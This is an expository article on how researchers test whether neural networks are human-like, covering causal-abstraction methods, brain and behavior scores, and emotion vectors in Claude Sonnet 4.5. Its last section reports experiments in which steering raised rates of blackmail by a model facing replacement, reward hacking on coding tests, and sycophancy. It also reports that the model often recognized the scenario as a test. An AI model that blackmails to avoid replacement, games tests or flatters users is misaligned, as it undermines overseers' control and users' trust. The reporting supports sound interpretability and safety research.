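| Direction halfway between the units | (15, 3) | 12 |

Swapping either unit alone doesn't give the predicted 12, but swapping the activation's component along (1, 1)/√2 does. The network therefore has a variable for a + b, spread over both units.

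*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds such directions by training. If h is the activation for the base input and h′ the activation for the source input, DAS performs the swap

h_new = h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh),

where the columns of R are one or more directions of length one, all at right angles to each other. DAS starts from arbitrary directions, carries out many swaps, and adjusts R to bring the network's answers closer to the algorithm's predictions. The network's own weights stay fixed. Researchers then measure the IIA on pairs that played no part in the training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form, in which an invertible function rearranges the activation into separate parts, one for each variable and one for everything that doesn't affect behavior.

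Feucht and colleagues used DAS to track how Llama represents the months from step to step. Just before the step that contains the 28 units, swapping the starting month between prompts changed the answer as predicted nearly every time. Just after it, these swaps worked about 80 percentage points less often, while swaps of the answer month began to work. The model evidently used the starting month to compute the answer at that step.

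A perfect score does not prove that the network stores the variable being tested. In the adding network, a part of the activation that stored a and b separately would pass every test for a + b, since swapping in both 4 and 5 has the same effect as swapping in 9. The original DAS paper, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), describes a network that seemed to have a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". The match was perfect, but the variable broke down into parts that represented the identities of the words. Another network's variable for whether two objects are the same did not break down in this way. Researchers can catch this kind of mistake only if they also try swapping smaller pieces of the part they identified.

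### Any network can match any algorithm

DAS in its usual form only rotates the activations. The definition of causal abstraction allows much more complicated alignment maps, the functions that say which part of the activations stands for which variable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit on these maps, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, given a few mild assumptions:

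- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

In the adding network, for example, the activation for (1, 2, 3) differs from all others, so an unlimited map can recognize it, compute 1 + 2 itself and label the result S. If a swap then sets S = 9 with c = 3, the map only has to return an activation that the network turns into 12, and by the third assumption there is one. This works even if the network never computed a + b. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

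The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so the researchers also tried to train some. Their language models had to complete sentences that introduce two people, Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to". The algorithm picks the answer using one inner variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. A nonlinear map reached 100% IIA even on models whose weights were still random. Those models cannot do the task, so the map must have supplied the missing ability. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

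More powerful maps also removed evidence about which layers hold a variable. In a small network trained to compare pairs of objects, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would suggest that the third layer no longer holds the variables in an accessible form. With nonlinear maps, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer.

### Linear maps, complexity and new inputs

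The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, to which the theorem does not apply. There is also a principled reason for this restriction: each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so it can easily use information in a linear format. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested on the names, the score of linear maps rose during training at roughly the same pace as the model's own ability, while the most complex maps scored near perfect from the start.

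But a linear test can miss a variable that the network stores in another way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) mentions small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store each symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a magnitude, so no linear map separates the two variables. At the time, Geiger and colleagues knew of no similar case in a large pretrained language model. Linear maps can also add some ability that the network lacks, since Sutter and colleagues sometimes found an IIA higher than the network's accuracy on the task.

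Another reply is to allow complex maps but penalize them. The same argument arose earlier over probes, because a sufficiently powerful probe can memorize its labels. Researchers proposed testing how well a probe learns meaningless labels, or penalizing it for the length of its description. Similar penalties for alignment maps would have some value. As the language model learned to handle the names, simpler and simpler maps became good enough, so we can learn something about training by comparing a trained network with a random one, using maps of the same complexity. But Sutter and colleagues point out that research on probes never settled how much accuracy should justify how much complexity, and they offer no principled answer for alignment maps.

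A stricter test is to try the map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on some names and tested it on others, the IIA was low. Geiger and colleagues build their defense on this kind of failure. They accept that every suitable algorithm is present in every suitable network in the weak sense of the theorem, but argue that a good explanation also has to predict what the system will do in untested situations. They cite research in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would cope with variants of a task, such as judging whether a price falls within a range after the currency is changed from dollars to Turkish lira. There is no reason to expect correct predictions in such cases from a map that works only by recognizing particular activations.

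The new inputs must differ substantially from the old ones. An ordinary held-out test set would not have exposed the nonlinear maps, because they generalized to new examples of the same kind, including in random networks. Success on the new inputs also does not show that the algorithm is the only one that fits. Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) for the finding that many algorithms can match the same network.

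### Is the algorithm the human one?

Even a perfect test of causal abstraction compares a network with an algorithm that a researcher wrote down. It bears on human-likeness only if other evidence shows that people use that algorithm.

The comparison of pairs comes from psychology. A participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation, such as "same" or "different". The natural hypothesis is that people compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results. Geiger and colleagues report that a trained network implements these steps, and that rotating its activations was enough to reveal them. This tests a cognitive model by intervention, but only on the network. People's success at the task doesn't prove that they follow these steps, just as a correct sum doesn't prove that the network computed a + b first. Geiger and colleagues describe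 evidence that would help. If a child who succeeds with shapes and faces has the general procedure and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed with shapes and arrows.

Schools teach children to add the units, carry the one if necessary, and then add the tens. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, adds two-digit numbers such as 36 and 59. Many of the features it uses are easy to recognize, such as features for numbers of a certain rough size or numbers ending in a certain digit, but the model uses them in parallel. One pathway estimates the total while another works out its last digit, and the model combines the two to get 95. When asked how it did the sum, however, the model describes the method taught in schools.

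This case is a clear example of shared concepts without shared causal roles. A person would readily name the features but would not expect the model to combine them that way. It also shows that a model's own explanation is poor evidence about its mechanism. The model presumably learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and learned to do addition separately. However, Lindsey and colleagues traced the steps in what *Circuit Tracing* calls a "replacement model", which substitutes more interpretable components for parts of the original and only approximates it.

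Feucht and colleagues found something similar in Llama by intervening on the model. The 28 units form groups, and each group computes the remainder when the total is divided by a particular number. One group computes whether the total is odd or even, another its remainder after division by 5, and another its last digit. Other groups use larger divisors. Together, these remainders determine the total, and no group needs a carried digit from another.

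Llama uses the same machinery for months. It represents them on a human-looking circle, with December next to January, but doesn't calculate with that circle. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, rather than moving halfway around the circle. Swaps between tasks confirmed this. Copying the relevant part of the activation from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to produce "February", and copying it the other way tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114.

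It isn't certain that these mechanisms differ from people's. An adult may well work out 36 + 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1, and people don't always describe their own thinking accurately either. The studies show that the models don't use the schoolbook method, but not that they add differently from people. To show that, researchers would need to compare the models with data on people's mental arithmetic, such as which sums take them longest and which errors they make.

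### Tracking what a character believes

Research on beliefs gives a result that looks more human. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) investigated whether Llama-3-70B-Instruct solves problems about characters' beliefs systematically or by superficial association. They wrote short stories in which two characters each fill an opaque container, and asked the model what one of them believes a container holds. If Bob cannot see what Carla does and the question is what he believes her container holds, the correct answer is "unknown".

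They hypothesize that the model tags each character, container and drink by its position in the story, such as "first" or "second", and stores the tags for a character and a container together with the tag for the drink. To answer a question, the model would use the character and the container to find the drink's tag, then use that tag to look up the drink.

One test targets the final step. In the base story, Bob comes first and pours beer, Carla comes second and pours coffee, and the model must say what Carla believes is in her container. In the source story, Carla comes first and pours tea. If the model had already retrieved the drink by the point of the swap, its answer to the base story should change from "coffee" to "tea". If it held only the tag "first", it should look up the first drink in the base story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

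When the researchers swapped the activation at the final position in layers 34 to 52, the model output "beer". When they swapped it after layer 56, the model output "tea". Each test covered 80 pairs of stories. Loose associations between Carla and coffee would not explain the answer "beer", so this is strong evidence for the tag.

The model's representation of whether one character can see the other also had the causal role a person would expect. The researchers took a story in which the character could not see the other's actions and replaced the activations for the sentences about visibility with those from a story in which the character could. The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the correct drink. The model therefore uses visibility to determine what a character knows, which is central to how people reason about beliefs.

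These are human-like inferences, but the mechanism behind them may not be human. Prakash and colleagues compare it to a pointer in a computer program, which stores the address of a piece of data instead of the data. They didn't test whether people use such tags to keep track of stories, and they warn against reading human-like cognition into the results. All 80 pairs also came from problems that the model had answered correctly, and the stories had only two characters and a fixed form. The researchers did find signs of the same mechanism in a more varied set of stories.

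### Removing the parts that make a model err like people

A more direct comparison needs both human data and interventions. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short problems about everyday causes. In a typical problem, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Other problems are about knocked-over glasses, or where a painting is after someone turns around.

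People solved such problems correctly only 71% of the time on average, and irrelevant details strongly affected their answers. Many psychologists would expect these details to make no difference, because they would expect people to use a structured model of the world. When coffee was on the table and the stove was on, 79% answered correctly that the coffee gets colder, but less than 1% answered correctly when the coffee was replaced with stew. Some participants may have assumed that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew, which is a reasonable way to read a short story. But carelessness doesn't explain the errors, since in a second group of 70 people, those who got a problem wrong tended to get it wrong again later.

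Many models made errors similar to people's. The best match was gemma-4-12b, an open model from Google, which was right only 61% of the time. Across 22 combinations of topic and question type, its preference for the correct answer correlated at 0.89 with human accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were right about 90% and 87% of the time, but matched people less well because they avoided typical human mistakes.

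Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the components responsible. They replaced the activity of each attention head, a component that passes information between words, with its activity on a slightly different problem. The second problem differed either in a relation that matters to the answer, such as "south of" instead of "north of", or in a detail that doesn't, such as a mountain instead of a painting. They classed heads with a large effect in the first case as sensitive to abstract structure, and heads with a large effect in the second as sensitive to content.

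When Studdiford and Lupyan removed the most content-sensitive attention heads from gemma-4-12b, its match with people fell quickly. Removing the most abstraction-sensitive heads reduced the match less than removing heads at random. The pattern held across the 15 models from which they removed heads, and again on new problems that differed only in irrelevant details. The models represent abstract relations, but these representations contribute little to the models' resemblance to people. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday causal reasoning.

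The interventions support this conclusion for the models, but removing content-sensitive heads also lowered accuracy more than removing the others, so part of the lost resemblance to people may reflect general damage. The evidence is less direct for people, since nobody can remove the corresponding parts of a person's mind. Their sensitivity to content fits pattern matching, but it would also fit an abstract model of the world that people apply unreliably. The study still shows a risk of testing networks against an idealized algorithm. If Studdiford and Lupyan had assumed that people reason reliably with an abstract model of the world, they would have rated the most accurate models as the most human-like.

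## What each existing metric tests, including brain and behavior scores

Brain-prediction scores measure how well a network's activations predict recorded brain activity, and behavior scores measure how closely its choices or errors match people's. Researchers often cite both as evidence that a network is human-like, although neither directly tests shared geometry, shared concepts or shared causal roles.

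### Predicting the brain from the network

A brain-prediction score uses a fitted linear map, but with brain recordings in place of similarity judgments. If h is the network's activation for an image, the map predicts one neuron's response as w·h + b. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes the procedure behind Brain-Score, a public ranking of vision networks:

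1. Monkeys saw 2,560 images of objects while electrodes recorded from 168 sites in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps recognize objects.
2. For each site, the researchers fitted w and b to 90% of the images.
3. They correlated the predicted and actual responses to the other 10%, and repeated this ten times with different test images.
4. The median correlation across sites was the network's score for IT cortex.

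Neurons respond slightly differently each time an animal sees the same image, so even a perfect model would have a correlation below 1. Researchers estimate this ceiling by showing the same images repeatedly. The median ceilings were 0.71 and 0.83 for the two monkeys in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*. Many studies divide the correlation by the ceiling before squaring it. With a ceiling of 0.8, this changes a correlation of 0.6 to 0.75 and raises the variance explained from 36% to 56%.

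Mineault (2026) reports in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* that networks account for about half of the variance in IT neurons' responses, and that scores have barely changed in ten years. Networks have become much better at classifying photographs in that time, but those above roughly 70% accuracy on ImageNet tend to predict IT neurons less well.

### Predicting the network from the brain

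The fitted map can give zero weight to anything in the network that the brain lacks, so extra content doesn't lower the score. Suppose a network has four units that encode four unrelated properties: poisonousness, redness, size and texture. The recorded neurons respond only to poisonousness and redness. The network predicts every neuron perfectly, so it scores 100%, but the neurons predict only two of the four units, so the score in the reverse direction is 50%.

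Muzellec and Kar made this second comparison with recordings from macaque IT cortex in *Reverse Predictivity* (2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026). They used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of thing, such as bears, chairs and faces, plus 300 drawings and other stylized versions (York University, *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence*, 2026). Networks that explained about half of the variance in the neurons often contained many units that the neurons could not predict. Predicting one monkey's neurons from another's gave similar results in both directions. The units that the neurons predicted well were also better at predicting behavior.

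Electrodes sample only a small part of IT cortex, so some units that look unpredictable may correspond to neurons that nobody recorded. The comparison between monkeys is a sensible control for this. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes a similar standard, that a model should map to and from an animal's brain as well as another animal's brain does. According to York University, Kar also suggests that networks solve visual tasks partly by strategies the brain may not use. Reverse predictivity can't establish that by itself, because units that the brain doesn't share may have no effect on the network's answers. Ablating those units would test whether they do.

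Training can also change the asymmetry. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, trained an image network with an added penalty that concentrated its variance in fewer dimensions. Although they used no brain data in training, the share of variance in the network's units explained by IT neurons rose from 12% to as much as 29%. The harmonic mean of the forward and reverse scores rose from about 20% to 31%.

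They describe the loss in forward prediction as modest, but judging by the combined scores, the share of variance predicted fell from more than half to roughly a third. Neither the forward nor the reverse score means much without the other. A network can get a high reverse score by representing very little. For example, a network with a single unit for brightness would do well, since a monkey's neurons also carry information about brightness.

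### Language models and brain recordings

A language model can get a high brain score because of how researchers divide the data. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalyzed three datasets behind an influential claim that models better at predicting the next word also predict brain activity better. The original researchers had randomly assigned sentences to the training and test sets, so sentences from one passage could end up in both. Brain activity changes slowly for reasons that have little to do with the text, so a baseline that used only which sentences were close together in time predicted it about as well as the language model GPT2-XL, or better.

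When Hadidi and colleagues kept whole passages or stories together, that baseline dropped to zero and GPT2-XL stayed above it. But word position, the rate at which words appeared and, in one dataset, a fixed vector for each word accounted for over 80% of what GPT2-XL explained. Position and word rate alone accounted for nearly everything an untrained GPT2-XL explained. The link with next-word prediction disappeared among models that take context into account. These results cover only three datasets, and studies with longer, more natural stories have often found the link.

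Even a sound score may depend on a small part of the network. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, used three other datasets of people listening to stories or watching a film. They fitted a map from all of a model's dimensions to all the recording sites, found the directions in the activations that contributed most to its predictions, and then fitted a new map using only the top few. Between 1% and 3% of the original number of dimensions was enough to recover the full score. On one dataset, an average of 20 dimensions was enough, whereas choosing the directions with the most variance usually required hundreds. Directions found with some participants also worked for others.

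So a language model could get its full brain score from these few directions and have almost nothing else in common with the brain. The other directions may still matter, since they may carry some of the same information. A few directions may also be enough because the recordings are coarse and may contain only a few dozen dimensions of usable signal. We also can't tell from the prediction what the two systems share. For example, the loudness of the speech was easier to decode from the brain-predicting directions than from the same number of high-variance ones, although the models had seen only a transcript. The brain-predicting directions presumably carry linguistic properties that tend to accompany loud speech.

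*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) reports that SAE features predict brain responses as accurately as the original activations do, and that the useful features are general rather than idiosyncratic. This suggests that the shared part is more than an oddity of language models. A feature can be general without accounting for much variance, so this result need not conflict with Paris and Finn's finding that brain-predicting directions differ from high-variance ones.

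Ordinary stories are poorly suited to testing whether models and brains combine words in the same way, because sentences that differ in structure usually differ in vocabulary too. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, therefore wrote 108 sentences in sets that shared most of their words. One sentence was "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director", and in others such people swapped roles. Thirty participants read the sentences during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. The researchers then used RSA, with no fitted map. These were the average correlations on the 918 pairs with similar words:

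| Source of the similarities | Correlation with the brain's language areas |
|---|---|
| Average of word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 |
| Five transformer language models | −0.045 |
| Separate representation for each role in the sentence | 0.070 |

The transformers treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar, even though they have information about the roles. When asked to rate the similarity of the same pairs, GPT-4 gave ratings that correlated at 0.838 with those of 502 people, higher than any other method. The role-based model also relied on GPT-4 to identify the roles. But the transformers' overall sentence representations give less weight than the brain does to who did what to whom.

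On these 918 pairs, people's similarity ratings had nearly zero correlation with the similarities in brain activity. Brain recordings are therefore no substitute for human judgments, and a network could match one closely but not the other.

### Reasoning models and brain activity in games

Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reason to Play*, used fMRI recordings from 32 people who were working out the rules of simple puzzle-like video games as they played. They gave text descriptions of the same game states to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before answering. In visual areas, the strongest models' activations predicted the recordings with a correlation of about 0.07–0.10. Programs that had learned the games by trial and error stayed below 0.015. Untrained copies of the reasoning models did much worse than the trained ones, as did activations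 in shuffled order. A correlation of 0.10 explains only 1% of the variance. Each person played differently, so the researchers could not estimate a ceiling from repetitions, and it is hard to know how much higher the correlation could have been.

The agreement concerned what was happening in the game, not planning. The researchers took each activation after the model had read the current state and before it wrote anything. Neither general advice about such games nor cutting the history of earlier states to a tenth changed the prediction much. The study didn't measure the models' planning, so it doesn't show that models and people plan differently.

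In *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models*, Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) prompted models to focus on reasoning or on action. The prompts improved prediction of brain activity roughly 2–2.5 times as much in frontal-parietal and motor-planning areas as in early visual cortex. This suggests that the prompts bring out information relevant to planning, but it doesn't show that the models use that information to plan as people do.

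### Matching people's choices and errors

The simplest behavior score is the share of questions on which a model and a person give the same answer. It needs a correction for chance agreement. If two systems each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68%.

A more informative score uses the probability p that a model gives to each choice a person made. The average of −log p is the *negative log-likelihood*, and lower is better. Suppose 60% of people choose A over B. A model that gives A a probability of 0.6 scores 0.67, while one that gives it 0.99 scores 1.85, even though both correctly rank A as the more popular choice.

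Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, applied this score to Psych-201, a collection of almost 26 million responses by 208,021 people in psychology experiments. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions post-trained to be assistants. The post-trained version predicted people less well in nearly every comparison. Measured in standard deviations, the average loss was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for training in reasoning and 0.07 for training with images. These effects are small by the usual conventions in psychology, but for instruction-tuned Qwen models the loss grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models continued to improve.

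Overconfidence can't fully explain the loss. Being surer of the same answers wouldn't change a model's top answer, but after post-training, top answers matched people's choices less often. The loss was largest in experiments on reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. Post-training can also improve predictions of people. Centaur, which was trained on human choices, predicted people better even in experiments that were new to it.

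This may not conflict with Studdiford and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of a match with human similarity judgments, because the two studies measured different behavior. Instruction tuning may help a model say which objects are alike and also make it less likely to fall for the traps in a reasoning experiment. In the game study, the match with people also depended on what the researchers measured. The models took about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, but they needed a median of 45–88 steps to win it again, compared with 32 for people. This was partly because the smaller models repeated detours from their first win. DeepSeek V4-Pro learned most like people, but Qwen3.5-35B-A3B predicted brain activity best.

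### What behavior leaves undetermined

Behavior alone cannot establish any of the three levels. The copying and stretching networks behaved identically despite their different geometries. Behavior also doesn't show which concepts a network has. A table of every possible question about mushrooms and its answer would give perfect answers without any feature for "poisonous". Even when the concepts are familiar, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition, the model can combine them in a way its answers don't reveal.

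A failure to match can be more informative than a match. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* argues that a model equivalent to the brain should predict brain activity, but a model that predicts brain activity need not be equivalent to the brain. Similarly, a network that gives the same reply about one apple seed as about a cupful does not use "poisonous" as a toxicologist does. But a failure at one level need not count against another. The smallest Qwen-2.5 model's poor answers about similar words count against shared causal roles, but not against shared geometry, because its activations matched people's judgments well.

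### The metrics side by side

| Metric | Data compared | Differences ignored | Level tested | What a top score leaves open | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA and CKA | Human and network similarities | Rotation, uniform scaling, the readout | Shared geometry | Whether features match words, and whether later layers use the geometry | Separate scores for items of one kind; an untrained network |
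| Odd-one-out accuracy | Human and network choices among three items | How much closer the closest pair is | Shared geometry | Whether the sizes of the similarities match, and whether the network uses them | Agreement between people; separate scores for activations and answers |
| Fitted linear maps | Human judgments and reweighted activations | The network's own weighting of its dimensions | Shared geometry, in a weak form | Whether the geometry was human-like before fitting | The score before fitting; simulated choices from a known network |
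| Brain prediction | Brain recordings and reweighted activations | The network's own weighting, and anything in it that the brain lacks | None directly | What information the two share, and whether either uses it | Test passages kept whole; simple baselines; an untrained network; reverse prediction |
| Probes | Human labels and activations | Everything outside the probe's direction | Shared concepts | Whether the network uses the concept | Random labels; test items that separate the concept from what usually accompanies it |
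| SAE labels | Descriptions and feature activity | Most cases of the concept that the feature misses | Shared concepts | Whether the feature covers the concept, and whether the network uses it | Independently labeled examples; an SAE with a random encoder |
| Ablation and steering | Outputs before and after a change | The steps between the feature and the output | Shared causal roles, but only whether the network uses the feature | Whether people use the concept in the same way | Removal of equally active features; steering at natural strengths |
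| Interchange-intervention accuracy | Outputs after swaps and an algorithm's predictions | Anything the algorithm leaves out | Shared causal roles, if people use the algorithm | Whether people use it, and whether other algorithms fit as well | Linear maps; a random network; new kinds of input |
| Behavioral match | Human and model choices or errors | All internal differences | None directly | All three levels | Chance agreement; agreement between people; variants of the task |

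### How to read a claim that a model is "human-like"

1. Identify the human data. Similarity judgments, labels, brain recordings and choices can disagree with one another, and so can laypeople and experts.
2. Find out what the researchers fitted to those data. If they trained a map or picked the best layer, look for the score without that step.
3. Compare the score with a floor and a ceiling. An untrained network or a simple baseline gives the floor, and agreement between people or between repeated recordings gives the ceiling.
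4. Think of an easier property that could produce the same score, such as broad categories or word rate, and check whether the researchers ruled it out.
5. Check whether they changed anything inside the network. If they didn't, they have little evidence that the network uses what it represents.
6. If they did, look for separate evidence of how people perform the task.
7. Replace "human-like" with what the researchers measured. "Language models represent language as the brain does" might become "a few dozen dimensions of a language model's activations predict part of the recorded brain response to speech".

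## Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, examined at all three levels

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies with evidence on all three claims for the same features. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They conclude that it has "functional emotions", meaning that it behaves somewhat as a person under the influence of an emotion would, and that internal representations of emotion concepts produce this behavior. They don't claim that it feels anything. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, Nicole Rust compares this usage to saying that a laptop has memory, which nobody takes to mean that the laptop experiences remembering. But she thinks a word other than "emotion" would cause less confusion.

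### From stories to emotion vectors

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a hidden letter in a used book. Its instructions were to convey the emotion through behavior, dialogue and setting, and never to use the word itself or a direct synonym. The researchers then built a vector for each emotion:

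1. They ran each story through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token (a word or part of a word) onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. They averaged the results over the 1,200 stories for each emotion.
3. They subtracted the average over all emotions, which leaves what is distinctive about each one.
4. They found the directions in which activations vary most across emotionally neutral dialogues, took enough of them to explain half the variance, and removed those directions from each vector.

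Suppose the average activation is (5, 2) for "afraid" and (3, 1) for all emotions together. Subtracting the second from the first gives (2, 1). If neutral dialogues vary mostly along (0, 1), perhaps because some are more formal than others, removing that direction leaves (2, 0).

The last step can't remove a confound that appears only in emotional stories. In the published samples, characters wipe their hands on their jeans in stories for "nervous", "guilty" and "desperate". The vectors may therefore partly reflect Claude's stock ways of portraying emotion.

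### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions by their *valence* (how pleasant they are) and *arousal* (how intense they are). Sofroniew and colleagues looked for these properties using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for 26% of the variance and the second for 15%. For the 45 words that people also rated in a 1977 study, positions on the first component correlated with rated valence at 0.81, and positions on the second with rated arousal at 0.66.

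This test is narrower than RSA because it compares two properties of single words rather than people's judgments of how similar pairs of emotions are. It also omits the 59% of the variance that falls outside the two components.

Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the result particularly surprising. They expect that a simple word-embedding model might show similar structure, even if applied to the emotion words alone, and they treat the geometry as a sanity check. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, tested a version of this suggestion. He had Claude write 205,200 new stories to the same design and built vectors from Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model without assistant training. He also built vectors from its static embeddings, which are the input to its first layer:

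| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma, layer 31 of 46 | Gemma, static embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human valence | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Correlation with human arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Match with the similarities in Gemma's layer 31 | – | 1 | 0.88 |

An average of static embeddings ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "the dog frightened the man" from "the man frightened the dog". It still reproduces most of the similarities between emotions that the model has after 31 layers of processing, so human-like geometry on this scale is very weak evidence that a network understands emotional situations. Arousal is the exception, because the model evidently builds most of the arousal structure in its layers.

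The arousal result is also less reliable. Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated, because the second component matched it only in later layers and with all 171 words. With random sets of 27 words, the typical correlation fell to 0.43. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, repeated the analysis on two smaller open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The correlation with valence peaked at 0.76 and 0.83. The correlation with arousal reached 0.45 when Gemma had written the stories, but no more than 0.21 when Apertus had. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports that instructions to role-play or write in the first person can also shift the direction that researchers extract for an emotion.

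### Scenarios that never name the emotion

The evidence for shared concepts is better. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog has died after fourteen years. In another, someone who has been unemployed for 18 months gets an eviction notice. Just before the model's reply, the "sad" vector was strongly active in the first case and the "desperate" vector in the second. The "loving" vector was active in all 12 cases, probably because the model was about to write a kind reply, so a vector's activity at that point doesn't simply indicate what the user feels.

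A second test changed only the amount of Tylenol that a user reports taking for back pain. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, explains that as the dose rises from safe to dangerous, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active. In another version, the user feels great and wants more. The "terrified" vector was more active for 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, but only in later layers, where the model has combined the number with its context. A "poisonous" feature would need this sensitivity to dose to work like a toxicologist's concept. But because the user in this version is cheerful, "terrified" represents the danger, or the reply it calls for, rather than the speaker's feelings.

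Twelve scenarios are too few to estimate precision or sensitivity. Hollowell's results for Gemma suggest that the labels fit passages better than they fit individual words. He searched 47,274 documents for the token on which each vector was most active. For 52.6% of the vectors, that token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the", compared with 66% for random directions. A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both "desperate" and "surprised". The top passages also did little to distinguish closely related emotions, with "frightened" and "scared" sharing 19 of their top 20. Most top passages nonetheless fit the emotion when read as a whole.

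### Preferences, blackmail and cheating

To find out whether the vectors affect what the model does, Sofroniew and colleagues first measured its preferences among 64 activities. The model compared every pair of activities in both orders, making 4,032 choices, from which each activity received an Elo score, a rating used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (r = 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (r = −0.74).

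The researchers then steered the model with one vector at a time while it read half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the activities' scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen 50% of the time would then be chosen 77% or 15% of the time, respectively. Across 35 vectors, the correlation between a vector's activation and the original preferences predicted how much steering with that vector changed the scores (r = 0.85).

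That agreement between observation and intervention is stronger evidence than either alone. But it doesn't necessarily show that 35 separate concepts affect the choice. The same correlation could appear if every vector contained some amount of a single good–bad direction and only that direction affected the choice. The steering was also strong, at half the average length of an activation.

The behavioral tests used much weaker steering. In one, the model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 for this scenario because the final version too often recognized it as a test. In another, the model must write code to pass tests that no honest solution can pass. It can say so, or it can *reward hack*, which here means passing the tests with a trick that defeats their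 purpose.

| Test and steering strength | No steering | Toward "desperate" | Away from "desperate" | Toward "calm" | Away from "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail (0.05) | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Reward hacking, seven tasks (0.1) | – | about 70% | about 5% | about 10% | about 65% |
| Reward hacking, one of these tasks (0.05) | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Steering toward "happy" and steering toward "sad" both lowered the blackmail rate, so a single good–bad direction can't explain the results. Steering toward "angry" raised the rate at low strength, but at high strength the model exposed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. In a third test, steering toward "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more *sycophantic*, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear. When a user claimed that their paintings predict the future, the unsteered model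 politely disagreed, but the model steered toward "loving" called the ability a profound gift. Steering away from these emotions reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher.

An emotion vector might influence behavior simply by making certain words more likely. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that proposes this explanation for why arousal steering changes how often models refuse requests. The explanation could account for some of the blackmail, because the steered model's reasoning became openly frantic and the model may have continued in the same way. It is less plausible for reward hacking, where steering toward "desperate" increased cheating even when the model's written reasoning showed no sign of emotion.

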